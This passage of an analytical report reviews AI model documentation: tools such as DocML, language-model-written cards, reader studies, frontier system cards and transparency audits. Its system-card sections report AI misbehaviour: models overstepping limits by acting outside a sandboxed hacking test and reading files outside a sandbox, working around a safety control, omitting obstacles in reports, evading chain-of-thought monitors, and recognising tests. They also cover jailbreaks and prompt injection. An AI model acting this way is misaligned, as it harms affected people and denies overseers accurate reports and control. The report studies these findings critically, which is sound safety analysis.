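Bhat and colleagues concluded that developers need encouragement to document a model while they are building it, and wrote a tool, DocML, to provide it. DocML runs inside JupyterLab, a program data scientists use to keep code and notes together in documents called notebooks. A panel beside the notebook lists the card's sections. Hovering over a section's title shows a short description of what belongs there, and links lead to good examples. If the user exports the card with empty sections, DocML points them out. It also links sections to the code they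 describe, so that someone who changes the code can find the text to update.

To test DocML, researchers recruited 16 people who had shared a machine-learning model before and gave DocML to a random half. Everyone first learned about the model card proposal, then received a notebook and an incomplete card with three planted errors. They spent about 20 minutes choosing between two models and documenting the choice, and another 20 building a new model and updating the card.

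Three of the eight people with DocML added something about ethics, compared with none of the eight without it. One of the three listed the sensitive features the model used and described its possible impact on two groups of people. Two things weaken this result. According to a footnote, a technical fault meant that one of the three could only use DocML at the end of the second task. And if the same three people would have written about ethics anyway, there was a one in ten chance that all of them would be in the DocML group.

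DocML didn't make the cards more accurate either. Its users corrected 9 of their 24 planted errors, and the other group corrected 10. It did seem to save people a lot of scrolling to find the right code, which might matter more over months of maintenance than it did in an hour.

### Cards written by language models

Another approach is to have a language model write the card. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for measuring how well this works. It contains 2,541 cases in which a research paper, a GitHub repository and a Hugging Face page all describe the same model or dataset. Language models produced a reference card for each case. One model sorted passages by card field, three small models each drafted entries, and a larger "editor" model checked the drafts against the sources and combined them. Zhang and colleagues tried two editors and used the output of both. In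 a sample of 100 cases, two PhD students rated the edited cards well above the unedited drafts, although the students' scores agreed only moderately.

In the test, a model must write the card from the paper alone. Three other language models grade the result from 1 to 5 for qualities such as accuracy and usefulness. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct did best on model cards with 4.55, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini with 4.28. A separate completeness score is the share of fields filled in the reference card that the model also filled. Qwen3-30B reached 79 percent, and GPT-5-Mini only 22 percent.

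The ranking may be biased toward Qwen models. Qwen3-30B sorted the passages for the reference cards, an older Qwen model wrote nearly two-thirds of the drafts that the editors selected, and a larger Qwen model was one of the three judges. All the models tested date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The omissions are harder to dismiss, because Qwen3-30B's part in making the reference cards should have helped it find the same information.

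Zhang and colleagues checked whether the missing information was absent from the papers. They gave Qwen3-30B all three sources for 100 cases, and the two students' average scores changed by only about 0.02. They conclude that the model struggles to find facts scattered through long documents. They may be right, but this test measured quality scores, not the share of fields filled.

Fields on ethics and safety were among the hardest to fill in. When the sources had nothing on ethics, the three drafting models tended to produce similar placeholder text, so agreement between them mostly meant they had no evidence.

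An average score also doesn't show which errors are dangerous. A reader can check the licence in a minute, but if the language model leaves a failure out of a safety section, the reader can't distinguish it from a failure that nobody found. An invented red-teaming result could be worse, because a reader may skip a test that someone else seems to have done. The language model can also attribute a rival model's scores to the new model, since papers usually report them together. Zhang and colleagues instruct the drafting models to ignore rival models, which would help keep another model's robustness score off the card.

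They want people to treat generated cards as drafts and check them. Invented claims are fairly easy to catch, because the reviewer can look up each claim in the paper. To catch omissions, the reviewer has to read the whole paper, which is most of the work the language model was supposed to save.

### What non-experts got from a card

Even a complete and accurate card is only useful if its readers understand it. Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Model Cards*, interviewed ten experts in AI ethics, language technology and machine learning about three formats. All three described the same sentiment-analysis model:

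- a standard text card
- a Robustness Gym report, which shows how the model performs on different slices of the test data
- a mock-up of an interactive card, on which readers could type in sentences, upload their own data and choose groups to compare

All ten experts doubted that a non-expert would understand the card or know how to act on it. Six blamed the jargon, and three noted that even students of the field struggle with terms such as "precision" and "recall". Several objected to the ethics text. One said the usual admission that a model has some bias somewhere was a "cop-out". Another expert thought the model did well on one group of people, then noticed that the score was based on few examples.

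Crisan and colleagues next built a working interactive card and showed it to 20 analysts who used such models at work but had no formal training in them. The analysts read the standard card first. According to the paper's breakdown, eight could not correctly say what the model did. One mistook the training dataset's name for the model's. The analysts were confused partly because the model was adapted from another, so they had to piece together information from two cards.

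Eighteen of the 20 found the interactive card easier to read and understand. However, they all saw it second, after they had already spent time trying to understand the same model, and a researcher demonstrated the card to them. Much of what they liked also did not depend on interactivity. Any developer could give an ordinary card the same short summary at the top, plainer language, and warnings where a group was too small for a reliable score.

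Neither format helped much with safety. Only four analysts thought that the ready-made test sentences about sensitive groups would stimulate discussion. One asked how they were supposed to know which uses were unintended, and another took "bias" to be a technical term about overfitting, not discrimination. Two worried that more guidance on safety would give people a false sense of security. Crisan and colleagues conclude that unintended uses, ethics and safety are "too ambiguous to be actionable". That fairly describes the card they tested but is probably too broad as a general rule, since the PeopleNet warning about dark photographs describes an unambiguous safety limitation.

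### Experiments on understanding, trust and choice

These early studies were small and relied heavily on opinions. There seem to be few recent experiments on whether a full model card changes what a reader understands, trusts or chooses. (The download experiment on Hugging Face had a comparison group but didn't observe readers.) The nearest evidence comes from shorter or related documents.

In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) tested a one-page summary of an AI system's data, benefits, risks and safeguards. They recruited 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the US public, and used two supermarket systems, a checkout that recognises faces and a camera that reads number plates. Each person read the card for one system and a longer report for the other, then wrote an email for or against each system. Two of the authors scored the emails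 from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had read. Emails based on the card averaged 3.33 and those based on the report averaged 2.12. People also finished one to two and a half minutes sooner with the card.

The difference in scores is large, but arguments scored higher for covering risks, safeguards and a clear recommendation, which the card lays out in labelled boxes that can be copied into an email. The experiment doesn't show that people reached better decisions. It also can't show what either document added, because nobody wrote an email without one. Some participants found that the card had too little detail for a complex decision.

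Making a model's documentation easier to understand can lower readers' trust in the model. Bogucka and colleagues cite an experiment by Bracamonte and others, who gave non-experts shorter and longer model cards. Readers found the shorter cards easier to understand but rated the AI as slightly less trustworthy after reading them. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports a similar result for charts that explain a biased model's decisions. Adding explicit figures improved comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations and lowered trust by 0.26. Because the model was biased, the drop in trust is a good sign, and a developer who judged a card for such a model by how much readers trusted the model would draw the wrong conclusion.

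Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment on choice in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*. They had 330 people make 30 decisions each, such as whether a hotel review was fake, and paid them for correct answers. For each decision, people could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time, and poor ones 15 percent.

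Some participants saw no information about the systems. Others saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system and a third of the poor ones. Those mislabelled systems represented models that do well on a benchmark but badly on new data, a problem close to a lack of robustness. The table shows how often participants who used an AI system picked a poor one. The last column gives the expected share if they had chosen at random among the systems with a high label.

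| Poor systems out of ten | No label | Accuracy label | Random choice among high labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.1% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 56.6% | 34.6% | 33.3% |
| 9 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 75% |

Erlei and colleagues conclude that the label helps less as poor systems become more common. They describe the figures for six and nine poor systems as 15 and 55 percentage points too high, apparently by comparing them with the mislabelled systems' share of all ten. But someone following the label would choose only among systems with a high label. By that standard, people did about as well as the label allowed when six systems were poor and somewhat worse when nine were, so the main problem was the information missing from the label. When three were poor, people did better than the label should have allowed, which is odd.

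Another 30 people, also facing nine poor systems out of ten, saw a second label for data quality, which showed which systems were mislabelled. They picked a poor system only 7.7 percent of the time. This is encouraging for anyone who wants cards to report on robustness. But unlike readers of real cards, these people had simple labels that were always true, and they learned straight away whether each answer was right.

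The accuracy label did not significantly change how often people used AI. Even people with both labels let AI make only 58 percent of their decisions, although they could identify a system that was right 90 percent of the time.

### Starting from the reader

The information readers ask for may not be the information that helps them. NVIDIA's *Enhancing AI Transparency and Ethical Considerations with Model Card++*, updated in October 2025, reports that 90 percent of the developers the company surveyed considered model cards important and 70 percent would recommend them as they are. They most wanted information on performance and licensing, followed by ethical considerations, and asked for more on training data, safety and security. These results call for caution because NVIDIA was promoting its own card format and gives neither the number of respondents nor the questions. The order of priorities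 is still believable, since a developer can't use a model without a suitable licence.

A survey of investors or regulators would presumably have produced a different list. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that a company should begin by naming an audience and the decision it faces. Investors decide where to put money, governments what to regulate, and civil society groups what to campaign on. Borrowing a term from financial reporting, Allison-Hope and Wallace say the company should disclose what is "material" to that decision. Information is material if leaving it out or misstating it could reasonably be expected to influence the report's main users. A benchmark score, for example, may be material to an AI researcher but mean little to an investor. They also want reports to be accurate, clear, comparable between companies, consistent from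 year to year, and on time.

Wallace and Allison-Hope have a stake in the argument, since Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose draft disclosure recommendations the article promotes, and Allison-Hope consults for it. Much of their work concerns investors, who are not on Mitchell and colleagues' list of readers. Still, the argument fits the evidence from users. The analysts in Crisan and colleagues' study wanted to know within a minute what the model did and whether it suited their task, but the card was more like the summary of an academic paper.

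Under this approach, a company that picks its audience can also pick which questions to avoid, and the people affected by a model may never be named as an audience. Someone who uploads an open-weight model can't know who will download it. Separate documents could also become inconsistent, and one of Crisan and colleagues' experts insisted that standardisation was a critical part of model cards and worth keeping.

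*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a compromise for presenting test results, with one set of records displayed in two ways. Researchers can open a detailed view with the test methods and settings. Regulators and other non-technical readers see a summary by default, which states in plain language what is missing from the records, such as how the tester prompted the model. People interviewed about the design liked it, and one said that it saved a huge amount of time. Testing whether it helps regulators make better decisions would take an experiment more like the one with the ten AI systems.

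## What the system cards of frontier developers report

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, write cards far longer than the one or two pages proposed in 2019. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages long.

### How the card grew

Cards have grown partly because a developer has far more to test in a general-purpose model than in a smile detector. They have also grown because developers now use them to make the public case for releasing a model. OpenAI published a system card for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022, and its 2023 card for GPT-4 filled about 60 pages. Later in 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI each adopted a policy that names levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards a model needs at each level. To follow such a policy, a company has to test every new model, judge which levels it has reached, and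 check that the safeguards are good enough. The companies publish much of this in the card.

The newest cards date from November 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17 and covers GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Both companies had published long cards for the previous versions in September.

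### Dangerous capabilities

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could substitute for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 places the model at CB-1 but below CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

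Anthropic again decided that Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2, based partly on a trial with human participants. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Sixteen people used the model on a task about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and 16 used it on a task about rare earths. Graders estimated that the submitted work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen people in the bacteriophage group and 14 in the rare earths group said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. However, no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

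The trial is decent evidence that Mythos 5.2 speeds up this kind of work. It is weaker evidence of how much, because the 15 days and the participants' answers are both guesses about something that didn't happen. The teams also had significant trouble with the software around the model, so better tools might improve the results without any change to the model.

Anthropic found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited papers that were only superficially relevant. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these cards at length, agrees with the CB-2 decision but wants to know what result would have changed it. The complaint is reasonable, because readers can see the numbers rise from one card to the next but can't tell how close they are to the threshold.

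OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical, and rates both GPT-6.2 models as High for biology and chemistry and Critical for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Critical meant that the September model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes some new biology tests that also appear in the GPT-6.2 card. In one of them, Bio-Probe, a model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that the result will support a given hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics for the test. Using unpublished results is a strength, because a model can't have memorised them, but 21 is a small sample. If there were one hypothesis for each result and a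 model called 15 of the 21 correctly, the 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 50 to 86 percent, which barely rules out chance. OpenAI calls the test exploratory, which seems right.

### Resistance to misuse

OpenAI's September card has a chapter on robustness to jailbreaks and prompt injections, a topic the 2019 template left out. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model give help it should refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email, while it works for someone else.

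On OpenAI's internal test of injections hidden in outside content, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attempts, up from 96.23 percent. The failure rate therefore fell from 3.77 to 0.21 percent, or by a factor of about 18. That is a large improvement, but an agent that browses the web all day may meet many attacks. If each of 1,000 attacks independently had a 0.21 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is:

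1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.88

Real attacks aren't independent, since an attacker who finds one that works will use it again. OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, the automated attacker behind these tests, so unfamiliar attacks may succeed more often. OpenAI asked an outside company, Gray Swan, to run further tests.

For jailbreaks, OpenAI uses a stricter measure alongside the average. An attacker gets several attempts, changing tactics after each answer, and the model passes only if every attempt fails. A simpler test uses a fixed set of prompts, half of them from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training. OpenAI notes that comparisons with older models on this test are skewed because it had the prompts written to break those models.

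These tests cover the model without the product's filters, so they don't show how often a jailbreak would succeed against ChatGPT. They can still show when a new model is worse. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through a summary of the GPT-6.2 card. According to that summary, OpenAI found that jailbreak resistance had declined in both models and responded by changing where they refuse high-risk requests.

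In its September system card, Anthropic reports testing how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an influence campaign. The score fell in the range associated with the company's threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated (scores were too near the top to tell models apart) and the targets were simulated people.

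### Honesty, alignment and agents

Alignment tests check whether a model does harmful things on its own initiative, or dishonestly, while carrying out ordinary instructions. Anthropic's main test is an automated audit in which other models put Claude through simulated situations and score the transcripts. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. It was also less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, more often following instructions to say something it knew to be false when the harm seemed low.

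OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its staff's work. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is more persuasive than one from an artificial puzzle because the tasks were realistic. But the flags count only behaviour that a monitor noticed, and OpenAI reports in the same system card that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. If the monitor relied on that reasoning, some of the fall in flags could be because it missed more misaligned behaviour.

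The GPT-6.2 models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. This is one of the more useful findings for ordinary customers, who can respond by checking what the model actually finished.

The case of Mythos 5 illustrates the limits of an audit score. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that the model had shown a low level of misaligned behaviour in the automated assessment. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, gave it a hacking exercise that was supposed to stay inside a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

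Nine in 43 is 21 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 11 to 35 percent. This isn't an estimate for normal use, because AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards were off. It is consistent with the June result, since a model can have a low average over many simulated situations and a high rate on one kind of task. But a buyer could not have inferred from the audit how the model would behave in this setting. In the next card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

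### Safeguards and monitoring

Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers, programs that screen exchanges with the model and block the dangerous ones. It reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers still block some harmless requests, though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch. It also reports finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

Anthropic also monitors its own staff's use of the model. It found that Mythos 5.1 worked around a safety control in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions, sometimes after overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal. A rate just under 0.01 percent means a single request is very unlikely to be affected, but ten million completions would include nearly a thousand cases. The figure also excludes any cases the monitoring missed.

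OpenAI describes a similar system, which alerts people who can stop a job. With GPT-6 Astra, the company extended monitoring for misalignment to all external use in which the model operates tools. This monitoring is the closest either company's September card comes to addressing human control, which the 2019 template does not cover. A customer who wants to know how to stop an agent in their own product would need different information, such as which permissions to withhold.

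### Evaluation awareness

A model has evaluation awareness if it can recognise that someone is testing it. Signs of this sometimes appear in its reasoning, but sometimes researchers find them only in its internal activity. If a model behaves better when it believes it is in a test, the results in its card will make it look better behaved than it is in use. In tests of dangerous capabilities, a model that deliberately does badly (known as sandbagging) would also look safer than it is.

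*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) contrasts evaluation awareness with evaluation invariance, which is how consistently a model behaves whether or not it believes it is being tested. A model that recognised every test could still give valid results if it behaved the same way in and out of tests. Anthropic asks for this consistency in its constitution, the document that sets out how it wants Claude to behave.

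Anthropic used interpretability tools, which give researchers some view of a model's internal activity, to review transcripts from its automated audit of Mythos 5.2. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let that shape a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

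The figure leaves out whether those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made. cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Some arithmetic with an invented misbehaviour rate shows why the size matters. Suppose the audit finds misbehaviour in 1 percent of transcripts, and the model always behaves well when awareness of the test influences it. Then all the misbehaviour comes from the other 57 percent of transcripts. If *r* is the measured rate and *a* is the share of transcripts influenced by awareness, the rate without awareness would be:

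r / (1 − a) = 1% / 0.57 ≈ 1.75%

If a model recognised 43 percent of the situations as tests, the audit would understate the problem by a factor of less than two, and at 90 percent by a factor of ten. This calculation probably underestimates the error, because it assumes that the tools detect every case of awareness and that the situations a model recognises as tests are otherwise like the rest. Extreme situations may well be the easiest to recognise, and misbehaviour in them would do the most damage.

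The effect can also work in the opposite direction. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI incident in simulation. They found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

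Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. This seems right, because a developer could otherwise explain away almost any failure, and a model that wrongly decides real people are simulated is dangerous whatever its intentions. If a model suspects it is being tested, a good alignment score therefore loses more of its value as evidence than a bad one does.

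Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. It also revised the section on what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. OpenAI counts metagaming only when it appears in the written chain of thought, so the measure misses awareness that the model doesn't write down.

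In the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI reports that Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its chain of thought. Mowshowitz concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, people should assume later Astra models always know when they are being tested. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, but the two findings are worrying together because monitoring is supposed to catch what tests miss, and both now look less dependable.

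OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on December 3, describes the company's approach as a mixture of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, each with shortcomings. When the company monitors real work, there is no test for the model to recognise, but the company may learn about a failure only after it has happened.

### Outside testing and the release decision

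Anthropic ran most of the tests in its September card itself. It also hires outside evaluators and uses their findings in its launch decisions. One partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running programs safely) and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity but published it. OpenAI's September card has sections on tests by AISI and Apollo Research, a company that studies deception in AI systems.

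Outside testing is worth more when the tester controls what gets published. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) sets out its terms unusually clearly. The reviewers work at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and examined the August report that Anthropic's September system card refers to for its view of alignment risk. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But the review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it checks the company's reasoning more than the facts. The reviewers expect different terms in future.

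The release judgement is usually a few sentences long. A company may still release a model that crosses a threshold. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement, and the company responded with stronger safeguards and closer monitoring. The important claim in such a card is that the safeguards are sufficient, which is harder to test than whether the model can do something dangerous.

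Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the comparable threshold in its own policy. Mowshowitz disputes this, citing METR's estimate that AI is speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Each company writes its own thresholds, and a model that crosses one company's threshold may fall short of the other's. The two decisions therefore do not show that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at AI research than Mythos 5.2.

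Mowshowitz writes that the company gathers a lot of data and then goes by "vibes", mostly with good results. The wording is harsh, but there is no formula for turning a feasibility score of 3 out of 10 into a decision about biological weapons. The same company sets the threshold, runs most of the tests, makes the decision and writes the card. The card gives outsiders enough detail to disagree with a particular step, as Mowshowitz does, though few people have the time to read hundreds of pages to find it.

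Google splits this material between two documents. In November 2025, it published a few-page model card for Gemini 3 Pro and a separate report under its Frontier Safety Framework, its equivalent of the other two companies' policies. The card covers the training data, benchmark scores, intended uses and limitations, and briefly summarizes the safety findings. The report covers the tests of dangerous capabilities. The split suits software developers, who can read the card in a few minutes and may never need the report, but anyone who wants to check the release decision has to know that the report exists.

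### Comparison with the 2019 template

The long cards still contain most of what Mitchell and colleagues asked for, but in very different proportions.

| 2019 section | Nearest part of Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Model Details | A short introduction, plus a change log at OpenAI | Little on how the model is built |
| Intended Use | At Anthropic, a usage policy in a separate document | Few task-specific warnings |
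| Factors | No equivalent | Languages and under-18 users appear only as separate tests |
| Metrics | Explained test by test | Much longer |
| Evaluation Data | Explained test by test | Many private test sets, which outsiders can't rerun |
| Training Data | A paragraph or less | Far less than the template asked for |
| Quantitative Analyses | Scores for capabilities and safety | Many more scores, few of them by group |
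| Ethical Considerations | Dangerous capabilities, misuse, alignment and safeguards | Now most of the card |
| Caveats and Recommendations | Limits stated beside individual tests | More caveats, less advice on use |

Anthropic's September card has 49 pages on the alignment assessment, 40 on capabilities, and 31 on the tests required by the company's scaling policy. Another 27 pages are about model welfare, meaning whether things might go well or badly for the model itself, a subject the 2019 template does not include.

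The system cards describe training data in one paragraph. Anthropic lists publicly available information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data made by other models. It also describes how its web crawler treats site owners' instructions. OpenAI's description for GPT-6 Astra is a single sentence about "diverse datasets" and filtering. Neither company gives the basic distribution of groups in the data, which the 2019 template requires.

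Results by group have shrunk almost as much. Anthropic spends about three pages on a benchmark for social stereotypes and two on languages. OpenAI reports tests of how GPT-6 Astra responds to users under 18. These are useful, but most measure how the model describes or responds to certain groups, not whether it makes more mistakes for some people than for others. Anthropic's table of contents has no heading for error rates by gender, age or race. Such error rates are harder to report for general-purpose models because there is no single task on which to count mistakes, but a hospital that wants to use one of these models to answer patients' questions would still need them.

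OpenAI's change log is a clear improvement on what happened with Perspective. In September the company used it to add information about related models and to record health scores it had corrected after finding that it had misconfigured a test. But OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because it keeps changing the tests and graders. To follow a safety property over time, readers have to use the older models' scores that OpenAI reprints in the latest card.

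System cards give less space to robustness to ordinary variation than to robustness to deliberate attack. Anthropic's introduction to Fable 5.1 includes the sentence "Output quality varies by language." A developer building a product in Swahili would have to look for anything more specific in the multilingual results, almost 190 pages later.

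## Outside audits of company cards: missing, late and uneven reporting

Several outside groups have scored the documentation of a wider range of companies and found that many publish far less than Anthropic and OpenAI do. The groups disagree, sometimes sharply, about which companies are the worst.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known audit scores companies that make foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build products). Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), gave each of 13 companies one point for every item the company adequately disclosed on a list of 100. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern how people use it afterwards.

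The team asked companies to fill in a report on their own practices, and seven did. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the team used AI agents to search for the information and checked the results by hand.

| Edition | Companies | Mean score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 |

IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and four others were in the middle, averaging 36. The top three (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suspect that the largest developers want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

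"The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index" describes the drop in companies' scores since 2024 as a reversal of earlier progress, which is partly true. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37.

But the editions aren't very comparable. The team rewrote the list for 2025 and, according to the project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several items harder to satisfy. Four companies new to the index also scored badly. The paper's group averages imply that the 2025 mean would have been about 49 without them, so they account for nearly half of the 17-point drop. The 2024 rise has a similar problem, because companies could for the first time earn points by including new information in a report to the index team.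 They did so for an average of 16.6 items each.

The index is also a blunt measure of safety reporting, because every item counts the same. A company gets one point for publishing the results of its risk tests and one for publishing how much water it used in training. Only ten of the 100 items fall under the headings for risks and for mitigations in the model, and the 2025 edition merged the old heading for limitations into the one for risks. None of the 100 asks whether the people running a system can stop or override it. (An item called "oversight mechanism" is about whether a company has a body that reviews models before release.)

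Companies also lose few points for publishing a card late. Two items, on tests of capabilities and tests of risks, require the company to publish the results when it releases the model. A company whose card appears a month after the model should therefore lose two points out of 100, even though customers had no card while they were deciding whether to switch.

The index is strict about content, though, which is its main advantage over the keyword searches researchers have run on Hugging Face. OpenAI's system card for its o3 and o4-mini models has a section called "Model Data and Training", which says the data includes public information from the internet, information obtained through partners, and information from users, human trainers and researchers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave this a 0 on the item about how the company acquires data, whereas an auditor who counted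 headings would have recorded the section as present.

Wan and colleagues also found that most companies published many evaluations of their main models, but often with too little detail for anyone else to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test data, so readers can't tell how much of a good score comes from memorised answers.

### The AI Transparency Atlas

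The *AI Transparency Atlas*, also from December 2025, takes the opposite approach to weighting and gives safety the most weight. Two researchers at the College of Wooster and one at New York University drew on the EU AI Act and an earlier edition of the Stanford index to compile its list of what developers should document.

| Section | Weight | Examples of entries |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25% | Jailbreaks, hallucinations, deception (4 points each) |
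| Critical risk | 20% | Cyber risk (5), child safety (4) |
| Model details | 15% | Architecture (4), version (2) |
| Model data | 15% | Training dataset (7) |
| Intended use | 10% | Out-of-scope uses (3) |
| Inputs and outputs | 6% | Token count (2) |
| Implementation and sustainability | 5% | Energy use (1) |
| Risk mitigations | 4% | A single entry (4) |

The text mentions 23 entries, but the table of weights lists 36. Some weights are hard to defend. Adversarial robustness is worth 2 points and red-teaming results 1, so a developer earns more points for describing the model's architecture than for reporting both. Neither known limitations nor human control has its own entry.

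An automated pipeline scores the models. For each model and entry, it searches the web for public documents such as cards, technical reports and blog posts. Three language models read the results and each label the entry "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent". The pipeline uses the majority label and adds up the weighted scores. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3 in total.

At that price, anyone could rerun the audit every week, which no team of human reviewers could do. But the label "absent" only means that the search found nothing. If a company describes its jailbreak tests on page 180 of a PDF and the search engine misses that page, the company scores the same as one that never ran any.

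Models from xAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta scored about 80 percent, and most other providers scored below 60. Across all 50 models, the most points were lost on deception (148), hallucinations (124) and child safety (116). Each of these entries is worth 4 points per model, so the models could lose at most 200 points on each. They lost 74 percent of the available points for deception, 62 percent for hallucinations and 58 percent for child safety. Those are large gaps, but the ranking partly reflects the weights. Red teaming is worth only 1 point per model, so it could never have ranked near the top, even if none of the 50 models had reported any results. The sample also includes vision models, and it isn't clear how some of them would be tested for deception.

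The paper separately rated 100 model cards from Hugging Face on 11 categories. Over 90 percent of the cards covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65 percent had something on safety evaluation, about 60 percent on bias and fairness, and about 20 percent on interpretability. The paper's summary is that safety-critical categories "often fall below 50%", but of the rates it states, only the one for interpretability does.

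More importantly, the cards often mentioned safety evaluation, bias and limitations but rarely described them in detail, so the 65 percent figure has the same weakness as the keyword counts. It is also well above what most of the larger Hugging Face audits found for similar topics, which suggests that these 100 cards were better than average.

The paper also found 947 different section names in its sample. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, and even licences appeared under eight. The paper recommends that developers publish a short common set of fields in a machine-readable format. This would certainly make auditing easier and would probably remove some false "absent" labels, but it wouldn't make developers run more tests.

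### Top of one audit, bottom of the other

xAI scored about 80 percent in the Atlas and 14 out of 100 in the index, in the same month. Both results can be accurate. The Atlas gives 45 percent of its marks for safety evaluation and critical risks, and its authors note that xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1 concentrates on refusals, adversarial robustness and dangerous uses. The index spreads its points over many things that have nothing to do with those tests, such as data suppliers, government contracts and whistleblower policies. The Atlas also gives credit for anything its search turns up, while the index requires each disclosure to meet a set standard.

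Campsie, Hall and wisdom wrote in *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (September 2026) that Grok 4.6 was the first Grok model with any kind of extensive card. That is hard to reconcile with the pipeline's score of 80 percent for xAI nine months earlier. The pipeline may have been generous, or short documents with the right headings may be enough to score well. Buyers should check what an audit counted before relying on its ranking.

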